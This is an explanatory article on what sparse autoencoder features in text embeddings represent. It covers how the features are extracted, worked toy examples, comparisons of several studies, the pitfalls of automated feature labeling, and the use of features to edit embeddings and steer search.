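# What Sparse Features in Text Embeddings Represent: Topics, Tone, Rhetoric, Grammar, Numbers and Languages

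## How sparse features are drawn out of a text embedding

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a model produces to represent a sentence or document. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so software can compare two texts by comparing their vectors, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. Search engines use embeddings to match queries with pages, analysts use them to group documents by subject, and chatbots use them to look up passages before answering. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. A model may place a French recipe close to other French recipes, but no single number in the vector stands for French or for cooking.

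A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds a text embedding from a few entries of a much larger learned dictionary. Each entry is a feature with a direction in the embedding space. For every text, the feature also has an activation, a number that measures how strongly it is present and is zero when it is absent. People can name many of these features, such as those for legal terms, sentences that open with "Despite", modal verbs and French text.

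Sparse features in text embeddings fall roughly into six kinds: topics, tone, wording, grammar and layout, numbers, and languages. This grouping goes back to a gallery of examples published in 2024 by Linus Lee, then a researcher at the software company Notion. How far the features' names can be trusted depends partly on how the features are extracted.

### More concepts than dimensions

Rotating the whole embedding space changes every coordinate but keeps the angle between any two texts the same, so a search engine would return the same results. There is therefore no particular reason to expect each coordinate to be meaningful. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the equivalent argument for word embeddings, older vectors that each represent a single word, and looks for meaningful directions instead. In the classic example, the vector for "king" minus "man"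 plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", which suggests that gender corresponds to a direction.

If features are directions, an embedding x is a weighted sum of them. Write d₁, d₂, d₃ for the directions and a₁, a₂, a₃ for their activations in a given text:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

A 1,024-dimensional embedding can represent more than 1,024 features if their directions are almost at right angles to one another. At most 1,024 directions can be exactly at right angles, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. Representing features this way is called superposition. It causes interference: when one feature is active, every feature whose direction leans slightly towards it looks slightly active too. Interference stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning that each text contains only a handful of them. A sentence, for example,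 is usually in one language and about one or two things. Elhage and colleagues point to a result from mathematics, compressed sensing, which makes superposition plausible. Squeezing a vector into fewer dimensions normally destroys information, but one can often recover the original if most of its entries were zero.

They also built networks small enough to draw, including one that had five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network learned to store the two most important ones at right angles and drop the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

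Superposition in real embeddings is less certain than confident use of the term suggests. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, call it "a hypothesis, not an established fact" for large language models. They add that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so finding such features does not prove that superposition exists. The geometry of a trained dictionary is also weak evidence. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted 12,288 features to embeddings of 1,024 dimensions and found an average absolute cosine of 0.041 between pairs of feature directions. They interpret this as a sign that the features are distinct, but random directions in 1,024 dimensions would average about 0.025, so a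 figure near zero is close to guaranteed.

The assumption of one direction per feature may also be too simple. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) proposes a version of the hypothesis in which some features need several dimensions. A dictionary with one direction per entry would have to split such a feature across several entries.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

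In the 1990s, neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers developed methods for describing data with a few items from an oversized dictionary, which they called sparse coding. These methods usually searched separately for the best few items for every data point, which is too slow for the amount of data that language models produce. An SAE instead uses an encoder that computes the activations in one step.

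Let x be an embedding of d numbers and let the dictionary have n features, with n larger than d. In the standard form, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the encoder and decoder are:

a = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Da + b

Here a is the list of n activations and x̂ ("x hat") is the reconstructed embedding. E is a matrix with one row per feature, D is a matrix with one column per feature, and b and c are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of D are the feature directions. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over the corpus:

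‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant λ, so a larger λ gives fewer active features. The sum is a substitute for the number of active features, which gradient descent cannot reduce directly because it does not change under small adjustments.

The L1 penalty has two side effects. First, as Barez and colleagues describe, training could lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by making every activation tiny and lengthening the columns of D to compensate. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of each column at one. The second side effect is shrinkage, in which activations come out too small. For a single feature with true strength s in a text and activation a, the loss is (s − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = s − λ/2, below the true value. *From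 Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that activations under an L1 penalty systematically understate how strongly features are present.

Gao and colleagues popularised a different way to force sparsity, top-k. The encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero:

a = TopK(E(x − b))

The decoder is unchanged, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. This removes the shrinkage and lets the designer choose the number of active features directly. However, a feature that never makes the top k receives no gradient and can remain inactive permanently. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead in this way when they took no countermeasures. When they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trained dead features to predict the reconstruction error left by the live ones, only 7% were dead in a dictionary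 of 16 million.

With top-k and k = 32, a feature may also be zero for either of two reasons: its property is absent from the text, or 32 other features scored higher. The limit is the same for a five-word sentence as for one dense with content. A variant called batch top-k shares the limit across a batch of texts, so some can have more active features than others.

Neither loss measures meaning. Training finds directions that can rebuild each vector from only a few of them, and a person or a language model has to work out afterwards what, if anything, each direction corresponds to in the texts. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a number that the network computes and a concept as a characteristic that one can describe in words. They call a feature interpretable if its values track the presence of a single concept.

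### A small example, there and back

A toy example has an embedding of three numbers and a dictionary of six features. The encoder uses the same six directions as the decoder, as Shin and Kim also chose for their full-sized SAE. Both offsets are initially zero.

A sentence from a French contract has the embedding x = (3, 1, 0). The encoder multiplies x by each direction and adds up the products to get the raw scores below. The last two columns show the activations under top-k with k = 2 and under an L1 penalty with λ = 1.

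| Feature | Direction | Raw score | Top-k | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal terms | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| French | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Modal verbs | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baking | (⅓, −⅔, −⅔) | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Astrophysics | (−⅔, ⅓, −⅔) | −1.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Web addresses | (−⅔, −⅔, ⅓) | −2.67 | 0 | 0 |

The contract has nothing to do with baking, so its baking score of 0.33 is interference, caused by the baking direction overlapping slightly with the direction for legal terms. Top-k discards this score. The decoder then computes 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0) = (3, 1, 0) and recovers the embedding exactly.

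Under the L1 penalty, the offset c can do the filtering. With c = −0.5 for every feature, baking falls below zero and is set to zero, but legal terms also drop to 2.5 and French to 0.5. The decoder returns (2.5, 0.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.5, so the loss is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5. An exact reconstruction would have no error but a penalty of 4, so training favors the reduced values. This shrinkage takes a larger share of weak features than of strong ones, and here French loses half its strength while legal terms lose a sixth.

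A court ruling about a telescope, with legal terms at 3 and astrophysics at 1, has the embedding (2.33, 0.33, −0.67). The raw scores are 2.33 for legal terms, 1 for baking and −1 for astrophysics, so top-k with k = 2 keeps legal terms and baking and drops astrophysics. The directions for legal terms and astrophysics point largely away from each other, so each feature cancels part of the other's score. Six features in three dimensions work only if such pairs seldom occur together. Overlaps are far smaller in an embedding of a thousand dimensions, so mistakes this large should be rare there, but features with related or opposed directions can still distort one another's scores.

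### From film dialogue to Lee's gallery

Sparse codes for sentences predate the recent work on SAEs. In *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018) trained a network to compress a sentence into 500 numbers and reconstruct the sentence from them. They trained it on more than 500,000 sentences of film dialogue and, separately, on more than 600,000 image captions. They then used k-SVD, a classical dictionary algorithm, to recode the 500 numbers as 2,000, nearly all of them zero. In other versions they built the sparsity into the network itself, once with a top-k step like the one above.

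On the captions, one dimension of the top-k model grouped sentences about something lying on something else, such as a cat on a suitcase, a man on a beach or items on a surface. Another grouped sentences about parked vehicles, but also included a bowl of food and a boy on a bench. A third grouped sentences that open with "there is a", which share wording rather than subject matter. Other dimensions made no sense to the researchers; the top sentences of one ranged from goats to kites to bed sheets. On average, the top sentences of a dimension were only slightly closer in meaning in the k-SVD code than in the ordinary dense embedding. On a scale of word-meaning distance where identical sentences score zero, they scored −2.86 in the k-SVD code and −3.00 in the dense embedding, while random pairs of captions scored −3.12.

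Lee applied the idea at a larger scale between December 2023 and February 2024. He used Contra, a family of embedding models that can also turn a vector back into text, so he could change a feature's activation and read the result. He split a general English corpus into about 31 million sentences, embedded each one, and trained SAEs on the embeddings with an L1 penalty. He tried dictionaries 8, 16, 32 and 64 times as large as the embedding and got good results only with the smallest. GPT-4 labeled the features based on sentences that activated them.

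From these dictionaries Lee assembled a gallery under six headings:

- **Topic**, with features for legal concepts, cell biology, railways, baking, astrophysics and farming.
- **Sentiment and tone.**
- **Specific words or phrasing**, such as a sentence starting with the letter L, an opening "Despite" that signals contrast, or the "not this, but that" construction.
- **Punctuation, grammar and structure**, such as strings of adjectives separated by commas, the modal verbs "can" and "could", or the dash that begins a bulleted item.
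- **Numbers, dates and counting**, such as the number two, the numbers 12 and 13, or ordered sequences.
- **Natural and code languages**, such as French, JavaScript and web addresses.

Lee picked the examples by hand, without systematically surveying any dictionary, and warned readers not to take the features in the gallery as typical. The gallery shows that features of these kinds exist in Contra, but not how common they are or how many muddled features he passed over to find the clean ones.

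The headings are also loose. Lee filed a feature for references to anime and Japanese games under languages, though most people would call that a topic. A feature for "Despite" at the start of a sentence could be classified by word, position or rhetorical function. Later researchers have sorted their features differently; Shin and Kim, for example, separate the names of particular people and things from topics. The six headings are still useful because they cover a wide range of features, from a text's subject, which is obviously useful in an embedding built for search, to its punctuation, which seems to matter little for that purpose.

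### Five studies and their dictionaries

Lee's gallery can now be set beside four later studies with larger or better-documented dictionaries.

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) embedded research paper abstracts with a commercial OpenAI model and trained separate SAEs for astrophysics and machine learning. They concentrate on three dictionary sizes. The number of active features rises with dictionary size, so either could explain a difference between their small and large dictionaries. Shin and Kim embedded Wikipedia sentences with E5, an openly available search model.

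In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on token vectors from three search models. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a search model computes a vector for each one before merging them into an embedding. The researchers added up each feature's activations over a document and used the totals like word counts in a classical search formula. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) also worked with tokens, but used Llama 3.3 70B, a model that generates text. For each document, they recorded each feature's highest activation on any token. They used an existing SAE from the company Goodfire, which has an average of 121 active features per token according to its model card. Goodfire removed features for toxic content before releasing the SAE, so researchers can't infer anything about Llama from the absence of a feature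 for insults, for instance.

| Study | Source of the vectors | Unit of text | Training corpus | Dictionary size | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Contra, 512 to 2,048 dimensions | Sentence | About 31 million English sentences | 8 times the embedding; about 8,000 at 1,024 dimensions | Not fixed (L1 penalty) |
| O'Neill and colleagues | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small, 1,536 dimensions | Abstract | 272,000 abstracts in astrophysics, 153,000 in machine learning | 3,072; 6,144; 9,216 | 16; 32; 64 (top-k) |
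| Shin and Kim | E5-large-v2, 1,024 dimensions | Sentence | 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences | 12,288 | 32 (top-k) |
| Clavié and colleagues | Contriever, Nomic and GTE-ModernColBERT | Token, summed per document | Educational web pages | 32,768 | 16 per token (top-k) |
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, layer 50 | Token, maximum per document | Chatbot conversations | 65,536, of which 61,521 have labels | 121 per token on average |

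The corpus limits which features a dictionary can contain. Shin and Kim removed web addresses and leftover page markup from their Wikipedia text, and dropped sentences of fewer than five words to get rid of headings and list items. If their dictionary has no feature for web addresses or bulleted lists, the cause may be this cleaning rather than E5. Similarly, a dictionary trained on research abstracts may lack features for recipes or JavaScript because abstracts contain little of either.

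The density of a feature is the fraction of texts in a corpus on which it is active. With top-k, the settings determine the average density. Shin and Kim's 32 active features out of 12,288 give an average of 0.26%, or roughly 10,000 sentences per feature. Their median is only about 0.001%, or some 38 sentences, so a minority of features must account for most of the activity. O'Neill and colleagues' smallest astrophysics dictionary works out to about 1,400 abstracts per feature on average. Lee plotted the densities of all features during training and saw two groups: a large spike of dead or extremely rare features that made little sense, and a smaller bump of more frequent ones that people could interpret. He came to treat a clear second bump as the best sign of a successful run.

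No dictionary captures everything in the embedding. Shin and Kim's features account for 92.6% of the variance in their vectors, compared with 91.4% for a dictionary a third of the size. O'Neill and colleagues fitted a curve in which the error falls as a power of dictionary size, with an exponent between 0.12 and 0.18, so doubling the dictionary removes only about a tenth of the remaining error. The search engine still uses the part of the embedding that the dictionary misses, but that part has no features or labels.

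### Whole-text features and pooled token features

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, and Shin and Kim decompose the vector that a search engine would store. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) does the same, applying an SAE to the vectors of another search model. If a feature in one of these dictionaries is reliably active on French text and inactive on other text, the embedding contains information about whether the text is French, and changing the feature's activation changes the vector that the search engine compares.

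A French feature learned from tokens shows that the network represents French as it processes each word piece. It does not show whether that information remains after the word pieces' vectors are merged into one, and neither Clavié and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues set out to answer that question.

The pooling rule, which combines token activations into one list per document, also affects what a feature represents. Jiang and colleagues take the maximum, so a long English report with one quoted French phrase can score as high for French as a text written entirely in French. Clavié and colleagues take the sum, which grows with every repetition, and found that this worked slightly better for search than the maximum. A whole-text SAE needs no such rule, because its French feature responds to how much the French in the text has moved the embedding.

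The two kinds of feature are connected in one case, when a model makes its embedding by averaging the token vectors. Because the decoder is linear, averaging the token activations and decoding them gives approximately the same embedding. The averaged activations therefore describe the whole text, but they are no longer sparse. A passage of 300 tokens with 16 active features each can have up to 4,800 different features active, several times the number of dimensions in a typical embedding. Recovering those features from the embedding would require them to be sparse, so some of the information in the token vectors may be lost.

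Search results from Clavié and colleagues give another reason not to assume that a feature found in the token vectors of the model Contriever is also present, or usable, in its text embedding. On LIMIT, a benchmark designed to expose the weaknesses of single-vector search, Contriever's top 20 results included 2.7% of the relevant documents when it compared embeddings as usual, and 51% when documents were ranked by features from its token vectors. This gap does not measure how much information is lost by averaging the token vectors, because the scoring formula changed too, and Clavié and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to scoring.

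With Llama the distance is greater still, because Llama is not a search model and the SAE reads a layer used to predict further text. In one example, Jiang and colleagues searched for texts showing a "model stuck in repetitive loop". Ordinary embeddings returned a passage that discussed loops, while the token-level features returned a text that kept repeating a French phrase. One picked example proves little, but it fits what one would expect, because a text generator has to represent how a passage is written in order to continue it, whereas a search model mostly needs to represent the subject. Token-level dictionaries may therefore overstate how much tone, grammar and layout a text embedding retains, and whole-text features are better evidence for those categories.

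## How a feature gets its label and how the label is tested

A dictionary of several thousand features is too large for a person to label by hand, so researchers use a language model. The model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a short label for what they have in common. Researchers then test the label, usually by having a language model judge from the label alone which texts should activate the feature. The label is still a guess, and both it and its test score can be misleading.

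### From top examples to a label

To label a feature, Lee showed GPT-4 up to 50 of the sentences in his corpus that activated it most, along with sentences that did not activate it. He asked for the most specific attribute shared by all the active sentences and none of the inactive ones. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, then a description, then a shorter label of four to eight words.

GPT-4 tended towards labels such as "Coherent, factual English sentences", which fit almost everything in the corpus. Lee found that such a label usually meant the feature had no obvious meaning, so he added a score to filter these cases out. GPT-4 estimated what percentage of the highly active sentences fit the description, and then did the same for the inactive ones. The score is the difference:

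label score = share of active sentences that fit − share of inactive sentences that fit

A label that fits every active sentence and no inactive one scores 1. If "Coherent, factual English sentences" fits 98% of the active sentences and 97% of the inactive ones, it scores 0.01. Lee considered a label confident if it scored above 0.8. He also compared training runs by how many features passed thresholds such as 0.75, 0.9 and 0.99, and found that these counts matched his judgment of which dictionaries were good. But all the active sentences in the test activated the feature strongly, so a high score doesn't show whether the label fits sentences that activate it only weakly.

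O'Neill and colleagues used one model to write the labels and another to test them. GPT-4o was given the five abstracts that activated a feature most strongly and some random abstracts where it was inactive, and wrote a label of up to eight words. GPT-4o mini was then given the label and one abstract at a time, and rated its confidence that the feature was active from −1 to +1. The label score is the correlation between these ratings and whether the feature was actually active, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Depending on the dictionary, the median feature scored between 0.65 and 0.71 in machine learning and between 0.85 and 0.98 in astronomy. Smaller dictionaries had higher scores, probably because their features are coarser and easier to identify.

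This test is stricter than Lee's because its active abstracts were a random sample of all those that activated the feature. But each feature was tested on only six abstracts, three active and three inactive. Random guessing would get all six right once in 64 tries, or for about 144 of the 9,216 features in the largest dictionary. A median over thousands of features can still be informative despite this much noise, but a single feature's score is not very reliable.

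A label's score also depends on the model that makes the predictions. In a trial on 50 features, O'Neill and colleagues replaced the predictor with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the correlations fell sharply, even for labels that GPT-4o had written. Scores from studies with different predictors are therefore not comparable.

The wording of the prompt may push labels towards topics. O'Neill and colleagues asked for "concepts, features, themes, methodologies or topics" and stressed that these should be highly specific to the field. If a feature responds to abstracts that end with a question, its top five abstracts will probably also share a subject, and this prompt directs the labeler towards that subject. Lee asked for shared "attributes", which can include an opening letter or a dash. O'Neill and colleagues still report some features that aren't topics, such as humorous writing and critiques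 of theories. It is unclear how strong the effect is, but one could measure it by labeling the same dictionary with both prompts and counting the topic labels.

### A score of 0.99 for a label that is usually wrong

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 sentences and a feature is active on 1,000 of them, all about steam locomotives. The labeler calls the feature "railways". That label fits the 1,000 sentences, but it also fits 9,000 others about commuter fares, signal failures and metro lines, where the feature is inactive.

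| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Label does not fit | 0 | 990,000 |

The label fits all 1,000 active sentences (100%) and 9,000 of the 999,000 inactive ones (0.9%), so its score is 1 − 0.009, or about 0.99. But if the label were used to predict where the feature is active, only 1,000 of the 10,000 predictions, or 10%, would be correct.

The two figures differ so much because the feature is rare. Let π be its density, s the share of active texts that fit the label and f the share of inactive texts that fit. Lee's score is s − f. The share of fitting texts on which the feature is active, called precision, is:

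precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

An f of 0.009 lowers the score by less than 0.01. But precision depends on how f compares with π, which is only 0.001. f would have to be about 0.001 or lower for the label to be right even half the time.

A small test is likely to miss the problem. A random sample of 50 inactive sentences has a 64% chance of containing none about railways, in which case the label gets a perfect score. With three inactive texts, as in the test by O'Neill and colleagues, the chance is 97%.

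Real features are often this rare or rarer. In O'Neill and colleagues' smallest astrophysics dictionary, the average feature is active on about 0.5% of abstracts. A label that fits all of those abstracts and 1% of the inactive ones would have a precision of about a third. Shin and Kim's median feature is active on only 0.001% of sentences, so a label that fits all of those and 0.1% of the inactive ones would have a precision of about 1%.

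How much this matters depends on what the label is used for. When the locomotive feature is active, "railways" correctly describes the sentence, so a reader who wants to know what an embedding contains is not misled. But when the feature is inactive, the reader may wrongly conclude that the sentence has nothing to do with railways. Someone who used the feature's density to estimate how much of the corpus is about railways would get a tenth of the true figure.

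Harder counterexamples would expose the error. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI published a set of labeling tools and an analysis of how labels fail. One example is a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Random inactive texts rarely contain "stop", so they hardly test whether a label is too broad. EleutherAI proposed taking counterexamples from texts that activate features with similar directions. For the locomotive feature, these would probably include sentences about commuter trains, so the label "railways" would fail the test.

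### Reading only the top of the range

The five abstracts that O'Neill and colleagues showed the labeler are about 0.4% of those that activate an average feature in their smallest astrophysics dictionary. Labels based on so few examples are open to an error that Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found in the sentence vectors of BERT, an early language model (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). They collected 624,712 sentences from four corpora and looked at which ones had the highest values on individual neurons, which here are the 768 coordinates of the vector.

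Among Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, its top sentences opened with a date and reported an event. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each corpus on its own would have suggested a clear but different label.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sets had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated a neuron, 82% of the sets that lay furthest along a random direction, and 14% of the sets drawn at random. The top sentences look alike because BERT places similar sentences close together, and the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be neighbors. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster furthest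 out in a given direction differs from one corpus to another.

Some directions kept the same meaning across corpora. The researchers sorted sentences into five bands by a neuron's value and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs passed this test. Only 1.9% passed in all four corpora, though that is still far more than chance would produce.

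Sparse features should be less prone to this illusion than neurons or random directions, because they are exactly zero on most texts and training has selected their directions. But the illusion can still occur. O'Neill and colleagues compared their astronomy and machine learning dictionaries and found ten pairs of features that pointed in almost the same direction (cosine above 0.95) but had unrelated labels. One pair was labeled "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" in astronomy and "Subgraphs and their representations" in machine learning. Both labels had scored well in their own field. The direction may stand for something more general, such as small structures inside larger ones, or just for words that begin with "sub". A reader couldn't use either label to predict what the feature does on text from outside both fields, such as a recipe.

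Lee acknowledged that his labels could reflect the same illusion, since they also came only from top examples. Testing a label on a second corpus is the most direct check, and it needs no new labeling method.

### Newer ways to write and revise labels

Showing the labeler texts that activate the feature more weakly also helps. EleutherAI labeled features of the language model GPT-2 and found that labels based on the strongest examples were too narrow. Labels based on an even sample of all texts that activated the feature did better, particularly on texts with weaker activations.

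*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, by Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), drops the assumption that a feature has a single meaning. The method takes 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, sorts them into five clusters by their text embeddings, and has a language model label each cluster. To test a label, the researchers have a language model write ten texts that fit it. The label's score is how often these texts activate the feature more strongly than random texts do, so a useless label would score about 0.5.

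On individual neurons of GPT-2 XL, the best of the five labels scored 0.85 on average, against 0.64 for an older method that gives one label. But picking the best label after the test inflates the score, and the average of all five was only 0.65. On SAE features, the best label did no better than an existing single label. Both scored 0.57 on GPT-2 Small, and on Google's Gemma the best label scored 0.54 against 0.58. This may mean that SAEs have already separated the meanings that neurons mix, but the scores are too close to chance to tell. The test also tends to score sparse features too low, because the published formula gives no credit for ties and a sparse feature is often zero on both texts.

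Other recent work looks for errors in existing labels. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) found that labels can be too broad, and that McCann (2026) found that they often don't distinguish between features. This could happen in the railway example if ten features each covered a different tenth of the railway sentences, because all ten could be labelled "railways" and score 0.99. In SAGE, a system from Han and colleagues (2026), a language model repeatedly tests and rewrites each label. This seems the most promising approach for text embeddings too, because testing a new sentence only requires embedding it and running the encoder.

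Meng and colleagues label features without using example texts. They add a feature's direction to the internal vectors of a language model and train the model's later layers to write a label from it, using up to 48,000 existing labels as training data. The best version agreed with the existing label for 52% of features in an ordinary test set and 56% in one with stricter quality checks, compared with under 2% before training. Agreement does not mean that a label is correct, since the existing labels came from top examples. When the two differ, the new label is sometimes better. One feature always responded most strongly to the word "forever", which the new method named exactly, while the existing label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states". Applying this method to a text embedding would require a language model that can interpret the embedding's directions, and most embedding models cannot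 generate text.

### Good labels for untrained networks

Even an accurate label does not show that the network learned the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on token vectors from Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on token vectors from copies of the models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 features from each SAE. To test each label, they had Llama judge whether the marked words in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

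In the largest model, the labels for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained original. In the smallest models, they scored clearly worse. Scores dropped to near chance only in another control, which gave each occurrence of a word new random numbers as input, so that no word had a consistent vector.

That last control suggests why random networks get good labels. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so an SAE can find a feature for "Tuesday", and the label "the word Tuesday" is correct. But the regularity comes from the text, not from anything the network has learned. Features in the random networks were mostly tied to one or a few word pieces, while those in the trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers, a difference the average label score did not reflect.

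Heap and colleagues cite two earlier results that found differences between trained and random networks, and they do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. In a study of one-layer language models, label scores separated trained networks from random ones. In the other, SAEs extracted far more structure from models trained on chess games than from random models.

A follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), used trained language models but randomized parts of the SAE. In its "soft-frozen" version, every feature direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Labels for these features scored 0.87, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The score was the share of correct predictions on 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 that didn't, so it has the same limitation for rare features as Lee's.

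This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the directions still had a lot of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any target at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would average about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn, and label scores measure only when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. In a stricter version that froze the encoder at random values and let only the thresholds and the decoder learn, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

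Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could check directly whether an SAE had found them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained 71% of the variance. The fourth type, top-k, recovered 43%. O'Neill and colleagues use this type, as do Shin and Kim. All four types found mainly the most frequent features, which is a reason to be more skeptical of rare ones.

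Both studies used token vectors, but the random-model control would be just as useful for text embeddings. If an untrained model averages its token vectors, the result still roughly encodes how often each word appears in the text. An SAE could probably recover groups of words that occur together, such as "court", "plaintiff" and "appeal", and a labeler would label that feature "legal terms". A high label score for a topic or a specific word is therefore weak evidence that the embedding model learned it. A feature that activates on many different wordings of the same idea is harder to explain by word counts.

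### Editing an embedding

Label scores measure when a feature is active but not what effect it has. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) describe labels based on the texts that activate a feature as correlational, and test features in language models by setting them to zero. They selected features whose directions pointed to a coherent group of output words, such as "perfect" and "flawless". In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the selected feature changed the model's score for that feature's top word more than removing a comparison feature of matched strength did.

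In a language model, later layers process the feature. A text embedding is the model's final output, so seeing the effect of an intervention requires something that uses the embedding, such as a decoder that turns it back into text or a search engine that compares it with other embeddings.

Lee used the decoder. One of his test passages described research on software that helps people become "clearer thinkers and more prolific dreamers". He raised the feature "Nautical terms and situations" in three ways:

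- **Addition** moves the embedding along the feature's direction. The result was strongly nautical, with sailors and engineers building "more fragile and colorful vessels", but lost much of the original wording.
- **SAE intervention** encodes the embedding, sets the feature to the desired value, decodes, and adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The output kept more of the original, including the software, and ended with crews becoming better navigators.
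- **Feature gradients** start from the result of addition and adjust the embedding in small steps until the encoder returns the desired activations, with the nautical feature raised and all others unchanged. The output kept the most sentence structure and ended with "better thinkers and more prolific swimmers".

O'Neill and colleagues show that changing one SAE activation by δ and decoding adds δ times the feature's direction to the reconstruction. Adding back the reconstruction error then gives the original embedding plus δ times the direction, which is the same result as addition. This contradicts Lee's expectation that SAE intervention would be cleaner than addition because the SAE has learned to undo interference. The difference between Lee's first two outputs must have another cause, perhaps a different strength or chance variation in the generated text.

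The French contract from the earlier toy example shows that feature gradients are different. The table gives the activations for the original and for two edits that each raise the baking feature by 1, using the encoder without offsets or a top-k limit.

| Embedding | Legal terms | French | Baking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (3, 1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Addition: (3.33, 0.33, −0.67) | 3.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
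| Feature gradients: (3, 1, −1.5) | 3 | 1 | 1.33 |

The baking direction points partly away from French, so adding it removes two-thirds of the French. The gradient method finds an embedding that has the same amount of baking but leaves French and legal terms unchanged. However, it moves the embedding 1.5 units instead of 1, which could take it further from any embedding a real text would produce. O'Neill and colleagues tried a similar method on their abstracts. It brought the activations closer to the target when they switched a feature on, but not when they switched one off.

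Lee's impression after hundreds of edits was that addition works best for broad features such as topic, voice or style, and that feature gradients work best for precise ones such as a particular word or number. He suggested that a broad edit should also raise related features, since a nautical passage ought to have more ships, weather and travel in it. This is plausible, but he did not test it systematically, and he chose the published examples by hand.

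Unlike a label score, these edits show how a direction affects the decoder's output. If moving an embedding along a direction adds ships to the text, the decoder treats that direction as nautical, whichever sentences the labeler saw. Lee could also turn the passage into rough French. But an edit does not show that the SAE has found one of the model's own units of meaning, because subtracting the average embedding of ordinary sentences from that of nautical ones would also give a direction that adds ships. Korznikov and colleagues found the same problem in language models when they swapped features to change one fact about a city while leaving others alone. Their soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73 on this test and the fully trained one 0.72.

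### Steering a search

O'Neill and colleagues tested interventions on search. Let x be the embedding of a query and y that of a document. If all embeddings have the same length, ranking by cosine is the same as ranking by the product x·y. Adding δ times a feature direction d to the query changes each document's score to:

(x + δd)·y = x·y + δ(d·y)

The edit therefore moves documents up or down according to how far their embeddings point along d. This tests the SAE's decoder, whereas the label score depends on its encoder. In O'Neill and colleagues' largest machine learning dictionary, the average cosine between a feature's encoder and decoder directions is only 0.57, so a label could predict a feature's activations well but describe its effect on search poorly.

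The researchers took 50 real search queries from each field and retrieved the ten closest papers for each query. They then set one of the query's active features to zero, raised an unrelated inactive one, and searched again. A language model compared the two lists of results and chose, from five labels, the one for the feature that had gone up or down. As a baseline, another language model rewrote the query in words to make the same change.

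A stronger edit is easier to detect but moves the query further from the original, so the researchers compared feature edits with rewriting at equal distances. At a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original query, the judge identified the changed feature about 20% more accurately after feature edits than after rewriting. Editing whole families of related features worked about as well as editing single features, but it beat rewriting only when the edit reduced the family's activation.

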